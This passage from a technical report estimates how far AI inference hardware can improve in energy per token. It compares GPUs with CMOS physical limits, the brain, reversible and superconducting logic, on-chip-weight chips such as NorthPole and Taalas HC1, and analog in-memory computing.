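| One token, counting every operation | 0.28 J | 1.4 trillion | 4 × 10⁻⁹ J | 70 million |
| One token, counting only the output | 0.28 J | 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last ratio is correct, but only a machine that erased nothing until it finished the token could close that gap. For ordinary logic, which loses information at every gate, 70 million is the more useful figure. Lightspeed doesn't explain its figure of ten billion. Ten billion times Landauer's limit is 29 picojoules, close to the 32 picojoules an HBM stack uses to deliver one byte, so the figure may be the ratio of the energy of a memory access to the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit.

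### Why digital chips stop far above the limit

A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion occasionally carries the bit over it. The chance of this on any one occasion is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the barrier's height. With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit would be useless.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle, limiting the whole chip to one failure a year would require an energy barrier of about 64 *kT*, which is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or about 90 times Landauer's minimum. Accepting a failure every second would lower the barrier by only about a quarter. Tolerating errors therefore saves a lot of energy only if the errors are very frequent, as they are in analog circuits and circuits that use noise.

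Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which doesn't recover the energy in its signals. When a point in the circuit goes from 0 to 1 and back, all its signal energy turns into heat (Hanninen, Snider and Lent, 2014).

Wires add much more. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts the *CV*² formula gives about 1 pJ to send a bit one centimetre, or 340 million times Landauer's minimum. Even charging the 240 nanometres of wire that go with an average transistor on an H100 takes about 8,000 times the minimum.

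Shrinking the transistors shortens these wires but hardly changes their capacitance per centimetre, which has stayed the same since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance and so carry signals more slowly. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. Lowering the voltage helps more, but only down to about 0.2 volts. Transistors never switch off completely, and below that voltage they become so slow that the current leaking through them wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

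### An estimate of the limit for CMOS

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined these constraints in a simple model:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance × voltage²

They estimated the best value each quantity might eventually reach. For example, a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth switch in any cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overheads. The middle values below are the geometric means of their ranges.

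| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 picofarads | 0.63 picofarads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

At the middle values, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per operation, so a transistor that used no energy would save only half the total. Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which makes the limit 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. That is 207 times the 1.4 × 10¹² that an H100 performs.

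The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way (one standard deviation, or 0.7 orders of magnitude), and Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. If the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve, CMOS arithmetic has about a two-in-three chance of ever becoming a hundred times as efficient as the H100's, and about a one-in-six chance of becoming a thousand times as efficient. Epoch AI, the research group that published the work, still showed the same figures on its website in May 2026.

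These figures are optimistic for a complete chip, because the model counts only the short wires within the arithmetic circuits. If arithmetic became 207 times as efficient and nothing else changed, energy per token in the example with 64 conversations would fall by a factor of 1.3. But the estimate doesn't limit most of the hardware this report covers, because it excludes analog circuits, optical computing, computing inside memory and reversible logic.

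Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre, give a much tighter limit, putting conventional CMOS already within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency at the circuit level. A gate in a real circuit needs hundreds of times the energy of one minimal transistor because it uses larger transistors, drives several other gates and charges the wires to them. The slides also promote reversible chips, which look more attractive if conventional chips have little room left to improve. But Ho and colleagues allow for wires, voltages and overheads far better than any now in production, so the true limit could well be nearer to Sandia's.

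Recent progress in transistors supports some caution. The chip process IBM announced in June 2026 is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, according to Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*. That works out to 11% a year. Whole AI chips improve by 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), so most of their gain must come from better chip design. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 16 years, until the late 2030s, and Sandia's tenfold improvement would be used up by about 2030.

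### The brain's 20 watts

Advocates of new hardware often cite the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Lightspeed contrasts this with the kilowatt or more that a single Nvidia GPU draws, and *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) contrasts it with the 4% of US electricity that data centres use. Neither comparison adjusts for the amount of work done, and one GPU can serve hundreds of conversations at once.

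Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, makes a fairer comparison. (MACs are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of matrix multiplication.) People speak about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 J per word, or 3 J per token at two tokens per word. Using Chung and colleagues' measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs, he found that the models used clearly less energy per word than the brain. By the figures given earlier, Qwen 3 32B at its most efficient uses 0.3 J per word, a twentieth of the brain's 6 J.

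This comparison depends on what each side includes. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all the brain's energy to speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, because a person can't switch those functions off. The GPU figures leave out the rest of the data centre. DeepSeek R1 on a B200 uses nearly 3 J per token, about the same as the brain, when the whole facility is counted and all the energy is attributed to the output. If the body is also counted, a person uses about 100 watts, or 30 J per word.

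Words also differ in how much thought they take, so it may be better to compare whole tasks. Qwen 3 32B used 2,192 J of GPU energy to answer a graduate-level science question, and a brain uses that much in 110 seconds. Few people could answer such a question that quickly, though the model isn't always right either. The brain therefore has no thousandfold energy advantage over a busy GPU in producing text, and may have none at all.

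The brain and AI chips are closer in efficiency when compared by operation. A neuron fires about 0.7 times a second on average, and the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal each other. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used fall below that range, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach the lower end. If the central estimate for CMOS is right, 4-bit digital arithmetic could eventually be over 100 times as efficient as the upper figure for the brain. Sandia National Laboratories instead estimates that the practical minimum energy for an 8-bit operation is about that of one synapse firing.

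The brain's clearest advantage is memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits each, while the largest AI chip in the survey has 0.288 terabytes. GPUs match the brain's energy per token only by batching requests from many users, whereas the brain serves one person and responds quickly.

In the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, the brain performs about 21 to 210 trillion synaptic operations and uses about 6 J. If a GPU had to read 4.7 bits from HBM for each of those operations, for a single user and at 93 pJ per byte, it would use about 1,100 to 11,000 J, or roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much. Nobody knows whether a synaptic operation does as much useful work as applying a weight, and language models work with far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. If the brain does show that a gain of a hundredfold or more is possible, that gain comes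 from using a huge memory without moving its contents.

Brains also need much less energy to learn. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, emphasise that brains adapt throughout life on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. This difference matters a great deal for training, but not for the energy a finished model uses per token.

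The brain proves that a physical system can store this much and use it on 20 watts, but it doesn't show whether engineers could build one from silicon or which of the brain's features they would have to copy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and this slowness may matter as much as local memory does.

The brain does not mark the limit of what is possible either. Each synaptic operation uses 10 million to 100 million times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that wiring sets a much higher practical minimum for both brains and chips, and that a synapse needs far more energy than a simple switch because it does analog multiplication. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes his analysis. Two physicists hold views similar to the reply's. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor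 David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

### Reversible logic

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a circuit that erases nothing can in principle use less energy than the limit. Such a circuit has to keep enough information to reconstruct its inputs. For example, a gate that outputs only whether two bits differ loses information. If it also outputs the first bit, the two outputs together determine the second.

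Avoiding erasure isn't enough by itself, because the circuit also has to recover the energy of its signals. It does this by charging its wires gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation. If *R* is the resistance of the wire and *t* the time taken to charge it, the loss is about

(*RC* ÷ *t*) × *CV*²

when *t* is much longer than *RC*. Taking twice as long halves the loss. The circuit can then return most of the energy to its power supply and use it again.

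Reversible chips have to run more slowly to save energy. In an example from *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), a reversible chip at half the clock speed draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one at half the total power. By the same rule, a hundredfold energy saving would take a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. AI suits this approach because so much of its arithmetic can run in parallel, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). But electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of running an H100, so halving it would save far less than a second chip costs. Users would also have to wait longer for each token.

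Earlier reversible circuits recovered energy internally but lost it in the external power supply. The British startup Vaire has put a resonator on the chip to pass energy back and forth between clock cycles. In August 2025, its first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. This fits the energy-recovery factors listed in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which are 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. In May 2025 the company had claimed a 50% saving in initial tests, Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*.

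Ice River shows that net energy recovery works in ordinary CMOS, but its adder is far simpler than an AI chip. Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple and is aiming for competitive speed and size with its second chip, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*. Nobody has yet demonstrated anything near the 4,000-fold saving in Fanatical Futurist's headline.

### Superconducting logic

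Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Superconducting chips replace transistors with Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. The junctions switch up to 50 billion times a second and use 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ J per operation, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). That is at most a thousandth of the energy an efficient CMOS gate uses.

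Most superconducting chips, however, have to run at about 4 kelvins, and cooling them takes energy. Moving one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvins to 300 kelvins takes at least (300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2, or about 70 J, of work. Landauer's minimum is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvins than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that advantage exactly. A superconducting chip can still save energy because its circuits run much closer to Landauer's minimum than CMOS circuits do.

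If a real refrigerator uses five times the ideal amount of energy, each operation would take about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J including cooling, which is 3 to 30 times less than an efficient CMOS gate uses. The startup Snowcap Compute expects about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips after cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). That figure is plausible for logic, but it is still a forecast, because the company planned its first test chips for the end of 2026, according to eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing*.

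Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) came much closer to Landauer's limit in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. They used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, that could rest in either of two places. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and calculated the work done from how far its movement lagged behind the force. At 4.2 kelvins, the work per cycle was as low as four times Landauer's limit.

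The experiment moved a bit but didn't erase one, because erasure needs a different sequence of forces. Fridman and colleagues simulated erasure and found that it would take less than ten times the limit. In one of the pairs of resting places they tested, raising the frequency from 300 to 100,000 cycles a second increased the work about tenfold. The figures also leave out the circuits that would write and read the bit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, points out that refrigeration greatly reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

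For language models, the bigger obstacle is storage. Current superconducting chips fit about 10 million junctions on a square centimetre, a thousandth of the H100's transistor density. Even at one junction per bit, storing 70 billion 8-bit weights would take 5.6 square metres of chips, or about 80 full-size wafers. If the weights stay in conventional memory instead, reading them takes as much energy as before. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) models a complete machine for running language models, with superconducting memory as well as logic, but nobody has built one. On 1 December 2026 the startup Great Sky announced a partnership with the Belgian research centre imec to develop superconducting AI chips, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*.

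## What is saved by keeping a model's weights on the chip?

Keeping the weights on the chip cuts the energy needed to read them to about an eighth, or to almost nothing if the weights are part of the circuit. Chips built this way have used 70 to 250 times less energy per token than a GPU serving a single user. The saving is only roughly two- or threefold compared with a GPU serving many users, and one large system of this kind used more energy than current GPUs do.

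### Three places to put the weights

A designer can divide the chip into small cores, give each core its own SRAM, and load the weights there once, before any requests arrive. Each weight then travels a fraction of a millimetre to the arithmetic units. Reading a byte from this SRAM takes about an eighth as much energy as reading it from HBM, according to the A100 figures given earlier. But SRAM usually needs six transistors to store one bit, so even a very large chip holds only a few hundred megabytes.

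Stacking memory directly on or under the processor takes up less of the processor's own area. The memory is DRAM, the dense type that HBM also uses, and data travels only a very short vertical distance. The startup d-Matrix expects this to use a tenth of the energy of HBM.

A manufacturer can also build the weights into the circuit permanently, which eliminates the fetch and saves space. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that a programmable memory cell can be more than ten times as large as a read-only one. But a chip with permanent weights can only ever run one model.

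| Where the weights are | Energy to read one byte | Capacity of one chip | Chips for a model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the processor | 93 to 105 pJ | 80 gigabytes (H100) | 1 |
| DRAM stacked on or under the processor | About 10 pJ, if d-Matrix is right | Between SRAM and HBM | Not known |
| SRAM beside the arithmetic | About 13 pJ | 0.2 gigabytes (IBM's NorthPole) | 84, including KV caches |
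| Fixed in the circuit | Close to zero | 8 billion weights (Taalas's HC1) | 1 |

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving 64 long conversations, moving only the weights into SRAM would save about 13% of the energy. Moving the KV caches as well would cut energy per token more than fourfold, but the weights and caches together would fill about 2,200 NorthPole chips.

### NorthPole's 72.7-fold gain

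NorthPole, an IBM research chip made in an older 12-nanometre process, has 256 cores with 0.75 megabytes of SRAM each. Together, the cores can read 13 terabytes a second from their SRAM, nearly four times what an H100 can read from HBM.

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips in one server. Each of the model's 14 layers had its own chip, and the output layer took two. The 4-bit weights filled about 1.5 of the chips' combined 3.1 gigabytes of core memory, and the caches for 28 users, with 2,048 tokens each, filled another 0.8. The users' tokens moved from chip to chip in pairs, as on an assembly line, so nearly all the chips stayed busy.

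The server generated 28,356 tokens a second, and each user received a new token about every millisecond. The 16 cards drew 672 watts, or 0.024 J per token, excluding the host server. The headline figure of 72.7 comes from a comparison with one H100 serving one user.

| Hardware | Users at once | Time between tokens | Joules per token | NorthPole's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 1.7 | 72.7 times |
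| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 0.21 | 8.8 times |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 0.13 | 5.3 times |
| L4 (a small, low-power GPU) | 64 | 46 ms | 0.052 | 2.2 times |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 0.024 | |

Serving 16 users instead of one on the H100 removes most of the gain. Serving 64 users on a single H100 might narrow the gap further, but Appuswamy and colleagues give no result for that case.

Other choices also favoured NorthPole. The researchers measured NorthPole's power but assumed a fixed value for each GPU (700 watts for the H100), which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The GPUs did their arithmetic in 16 bits because the researchers knew of no software for doing it in 4. The H100 also ran far below its potential. It can read 1.5 gigabytes of weights in less than half a millisecond, but it took 2.5 milliseconds per token, so something other than reading weights must have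 caused most of the delay.

NorthPole is still fast and efficient at the same time, which none of these GPUs is. The L4 comes within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole's energy efficiency, but only when each user waits 47 times as long for a token.

### A larger model on the same chip

The energy advantage disappeared with a larger model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. The system drew 10.0 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens a second, or about 1 J per token. A B200 running Qwen 3 32B, a model four times as large, uses 0.15 J per token at a batch size of 512, and perhaps 0.3 J with the rest of the data centre included.

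More than half of NorthPole's 1 J per token goes to the host servers. IBM's power budget allows 615 watts for each idling server, 350 watts for its fans, and 50 watts for each card. For six servers and 84 cards, this adds up to almost exactly the 10 kilowatts measured, of which the cards account for only 4.2 kilowatts. But the cards alone still use 0.41 J per token, 17 times as much as for the smaller model.

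The most likely reason is that roughly two-thirds of the cards are idle at any moment. Each layer now occupies two cards, so every token has to pass through more than 80 of them. The caches leave room for only 28 users, and a user's next token can't start until the previous one is finished, so at most 28 tokens are in progress at once.

The results for longer conversations are consistent with this explanation. With 4,096 tokens of context, only 14 users fit. Each still received a token every 2.8 milliseconds, but total output halved, so energy per token would rise to about 2 J if the power stayed the same.

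A B200 with 512 users would be much slower for each of them, so the comparison is partly between a fast service and a slow one. NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is also several generations behind. The system can run small business models in ordinary air-cooled racks, as DeBole and colleagues propose. For larger models, the number of chips becomes the obstacle. The 84 chips together already have about the area of a whole silicon wafer, and a 120-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model would need 440 of them in 28 servers.

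### Groq and Cerebras

Groq and Cerebras have sold inference from SRAM-based machines for several years. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM, so holding 70 billion 8-bit weights takes more than 300 chips. Cerebras avoids most of the links between chips by making one chip out of an entire wafer. Its third-generation wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so two could hold the same weights.

Both companies mainly advertise speed. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, Cerebras delivers about 2,000 tokens a second to each user and Groq about 600. Converting speed per user into energy per token also requires the machine's power and the number of users it serves at once. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that designs like Groq's reduce the work of scheduling and launching programs but still use energy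 to move large amounts of data for each token.

Nvidia evidently sees a use for keeping weights on the chip. It reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's inference technology, and it presented a chip called the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

### Stacked memory at d-Matrix

d-Matrix has one product on sale and another on the way. Its Corsair accelerator, which does digital arithmetic inside its memory, entered full production in 2026. Raptor, the chip with stacked DRAM, is due in 2027, and so far the company has only a test chip, Pavehawk, to prove the stacking technology. Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*, quotes a d-Matrix engineer as saying that stacked DRAM has ten times the energy efficiency and ten times the bandwidth of HBM.

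How much that claimed tenfold gain would save depends on whether it includes moving data across the processor, which takes about two-thirds of the energy of an HBM read. If it does, energy per token in the example with 64 long conversations would fall fivefold, from 0.67 J to about 0.13 J. If the gain covers only the memory itself, energy per token would fall 1.4-fold. The true figure is probably nearer to fivefold, because memory directly under a core also shortens the path across the chip.

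Stacked DRAM may have room for the KV cache as well as the weights, which would be an important advantage over the other two options. But nobody outside d-Matrix can test this until Raptor exists.

### Euclyd's hundredfold claim

IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026), an article from 2 December, reports that the first chip from Euclyd, a Dutch startup, ran a complete language model in the laboratory and takes 4.1 pJ for each multiply-add in an 8-nanometre process. The article opens by crediting this chip with a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, but that figure is the company's estimate for a planned rack of 32 much larger packages, which it expects to reach full production in 2028.

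Euclyd's 4.1 pJ is not impressive in itself, since an H100 needs about 1 pJ for a 16-bit multiply-add. But Euclyd's figure may include some data movement, and the H100 uses a newer process. Euclyd expects to get below 1 pJ in a 2-nanometre process.

The planned rack should generate 7.68 million tokens a second from 125 kilowatts, or 0.016 J per token. At 1 pJ per multiply-add, that is enough energy for only 16 billion multiply-adds, with nothing left for memory. The estimate must assume a model that uses fewer than 16 billion weights per token, or arithmetic well below 1 pJ. The article does not name the model or the competitors that the rack is supposed to beat. If conventional chips keep doubling in efficiency every year, they will be about four times as efficient by 2028.

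### Weights fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, has given up the most flexibility. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B and can't run anything else. The chip measures 815 square millimetres in TSMC's 6-nanometre process, according to Zuhair in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*. It needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. The whole model fits on one chip, while NorthPole needed 84 chips for a model of that size.

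*The path to ubiquitous AI*, a February 2026 post by Taalas's founder, Bajic, reports that the company's HC1 chip gives a single user about 17,000 tokens a second, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, and uses a tenth of the power of its competitors. Taalas ran the test itself, but the speed is easy to confirm informally because the company has put a chatbot online. Willison (2026), an independent developer, says in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the demo is so fast that a video "would look more like a screenshot".

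Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the power as about 200 watts at 16,960 tokens a second, which comes to 0.012 J per token. As with NorthPole, the gain depends on the GPU's batch size:

- With one user, an H200 is 73 times slower than HC1, according to CBINEWS, or about 230 tokens a second. At its rated 700 watts, that is 3 J per token, so HC1 is about 250 times as efficient.
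- With 512 users, a B200 takes 0.15 J per token on Qwen 3 32B. If energy scales with model size, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 0.04 J, so HC1 is only about three times as efficient.

HC1 reads no weights from memory, so it doesn't need batching and reaches its full efficiency with only one user. The threefold gain is a rough estimate, but it suggests that little energy is left to save on a small model once a GPU is busy. HC1's 0.012 J per token is 0.74 pJ per operation for the whole chip, almost the same as the A100's matrix units use for the arithmetic alone, so going much lower would require arithmetic that uses less energy.

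HC1's answers are also worse than the original model's. Taalas compressed the weights to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality. A Taalas contractor who worked on the compression, kaitchup, writes that it "clearly impacts model quality". A GPU could also save energy by running a more compressed model. Taalas's second generation, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format, which should reduce the loss of quality.

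### When the model changes

A new model needs a new chip, though users can make small changes with add-on weights. Taalas lowers the cost by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers between models, and the company says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. The first attempt took much longer, since Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 and Taalas did not unveil HC1 until February 2026.

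Even if redesign were free, the operator would still have to buy new chips and discard the old ones. A chip that is useful for one year has to produce five times as many tokens a day to match the lifetime output per wafer of a chip that lasts five years. HC1 also holds only 8 billion weights, so a model with 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3, would need 350 chips. It would still need about 140 HC2 chips, which CBINEWS reports hold roughly 20 billion weights each.

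Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, had planned a chip with Gemini's weights fixed in the silicon, but Google shelved it because each chip would fit only one version of the model and its working life would be too short. This account comes from a report by The Information, relayed in 智东西's *谷歌被曝要把Gemini“写进”芯片？* (2026). The successor, known informally as Frozen v2, would fix only part of Gemini's architecture, so Google could still load new weights. Its engineers project 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as Google's latest chips, according to James (2026), *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*. Google could deploy it in 2028 at the earliest and has not decided how much of the architecture to fix.

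AMD is more optimistic. It completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs, which could handle the models that change often.

### Physical Foundation Models

Wright and colleagues want a fixed physical object to do nearly the whole computation, not just hold the weights. They reason that a few general-purpose models now serve most users and developers replace them about once a year, so a manufacturer could make new hardware for each version. They cite an earlier proposal to encode weights in a chip's metal wiring, with a predicted energy efficiency about 1,000 times that of GPUs. Their own proposal would also replace the digital circuits.

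The main example is a long tube of glass. The manufacturer would write each weight into a cube of the glass about a micrometre across by slightly changing how strongly the glass there bends light. A laser pulse would carry the input through the tube, and detectors at the far end would read the result. The pulse has to be intense enough to change the optical behaviour of the glass, because a neural network needs steps in which the output is not proportional to the input.

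| | 10¹² weights | 10¹⁵ weights | 10¹⁸ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the glass | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m |
| Energy per pass, glass | 0.0001 J | 0.001 J | 0.01 J |
| Energy per pass, GPUs | 1 J | 1,000 J | 1 million J |
| Gain | 10,000 times | 1 million times | 100 million times |

The gain grows with the size of the model. GPUs do arithmetic for every weight, so their energy use rises in proportion to the number of weights. The optical system uses hardly any energy in the glass itself. Most of its energy goes into producing and detecting light, which depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Wright and colleagues assume that this number grows only with the cube root of the number of weights, so a model a thousand times as large would need only ten times the energy on the optical system.

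For 10¹² weights, they assume 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs at 100 pJ each. These total 0.000002 J, so nearly all of the 0.0001 J must go to the laser pulse. They also assume that the glass loses very little light, even over many metres, and that inaccurate steps inside it still combine into an accurate enough result.

The GPU baseline is too high for current models of this size. It includes 1 pJ for every weight, even those that a mixture-of-experts model would skip. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, takes 0.33 J per token on a B200, including the energy used by the whole facility. If the estimate for the glass were right, the gain would still be in the thousands.

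That estimate is very uncertain. Wright and colleagues call their figures physics calculations rather than engineering designs, and say that their energy estimates for the surrounding electronics are probably not accurate to within a factor of ten. Nobody has built such a device or shown how to train a large language model for one. Wright and colleagues also considered fixed electronic grids, but left them out of the comparison because the results depended too much on assumptions about losses in the wires.

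### Caches, connections and quiet hours

Fixing the weights doesn't help with the KV cache, which differs for every conversation and so has to stay in writable memory. Llama 3.1 8B needs 65,536 bytes of cache per token at 8 bits per number. A conversation of 2,000 tokens fits easily in SRAM, but one of 32,768 tokens needs 2.1 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a NorthPole chip. An operator could keep long caches in HBM, but reading them would then take as much energy as it does on a GPU.

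The glass tube would also need a way to handle this. Wright and colleagues think that physical devices could in principle handle the interactions between tokens too. But 10,000 inputs are only about enough for one token of a large model. If the device had to read in the whole conversation again for each new token, then at 100 pJ per number, each new token in a 32,768-token conversation would need about 0.03 J for the inputs alone, more than 300 times the estimate for one pass.

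Communication between chips is a smaller problem than the number of chips suggests. When every layer has its own chip, only a few thousand numbers per token have to cross each link, and ordinary server connections are enough for NorthPole. The equipment around the chips adds more overhead than the links do, since 84 cards need six servers with their own processors, memory and fans.

Uneven demand is harder to deal with. A GPU that has few requests for one model can load another, but HC1 cannot. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests a day, each with a 300-token answer. One HC1 could generate all of these tokens in half an hour. If it drew 50 watts while idle for the rest of the day, energy per token would rise from 0.012 to 0.15 J, eliminating its advantage over a busy GPU. SRAM has a similar problem, because its transistors leak current for as long as they hold the weights. Read-only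 weights, unlike those in SRAM, remain stored without power, so an operator could switch the chip off between bursts of requests and restart it without reloading the model.

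## Can analog circuits that compute inside memory save more?

Analog arrays can multiply and add with much less energy than digital circuits, but they save far less on a whole language model. Two well-documented IBM chips use about 0.1 pJ per operation, less than a third of what an H100 uses at its peak speed. Simulations suggest a sevenfold gain on the matrix multiplications that use the weights and about a fourfold gain on a whole layer. The largest claimed savings, 40,000 times or more, come from a simulated circuit that handles only attention, the step in which a model reads its KV cache.

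### Multiplying with resistors

Analog computers represent numbers by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). The simplest analog memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device (how easily current flows through it). The devices sit where the rows and columns of a grid cross. Each input arrives as a voltage on a row, and each column collects the current from all its devices.

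Each device multiplies its conductance by the voltage (Ohm's law), and the column wire adds up the resulting currents (Kirchhoff's current law). Here is an array with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 30 µS, so 6 µA | 20 µS, so 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 10 µS, so 1 µA | 40 µS, so 4 µA |
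| Total current | 7 µA | 8 µA |

Weights can be negative but conductances can't, so designers often use two devices per weight and subtract one column's current from the other's. Subtracting column B from column A gives weights of +10 and −30 and a current of 7 − 8 = −1 µA. Digital arithmetic gives the same answer: 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.

A real array does this for hundreds of rows and columns at once, without moving any weights. But small errors in conductance can change the result a lot, because it is a small difference between two large currents. If the first device's conductance fell by a tenth, from 30 to 27 µS, the result would be −1.6 instead of −1.

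Flash, phase-change and resistive memory can all serve as the devices, and all keep their conductance without power. Other designs add up charge instead of current. They store each weight in ordinary SRAM next to a small metal capacitor, which takes on a charge that depends on the product of the weight and the input. Connecting the capacitors in a column combines their charges. Chip factories make metal capacitors very precisely, so these designs have much less analog noise. EnCharge, an American startup, uses this approach.

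### The cost of getting a number back

The rest of the chip needs digital numbers, so an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has to measure each column's total. The saving comes from converting only these totals and not the individual products. But *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) describes this conversion as the bottleneck for accuracy, and it usually uses more energy than anything else in the array.

*SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the energy of each analog-to-digital conversion. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma are all at Princeton, and two of them also work at EnCharge. They model an array with 512 rows and 32 outputs, which splits each 8-bit input and weight into two 4-bit halves, so each output needs four conversions, one for each pairing of halves. In their model, raising every converter from 9 to 12 bits adds about 20 millijoules to a job with about 3.2 billion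 conversions, or 6 pJ each. A 12-bit conversion must therefore take around 6 to 7 pJ in total, as much as a dozen digital operations on an H100, and is worthwhile only because it replaces many more operations than that.

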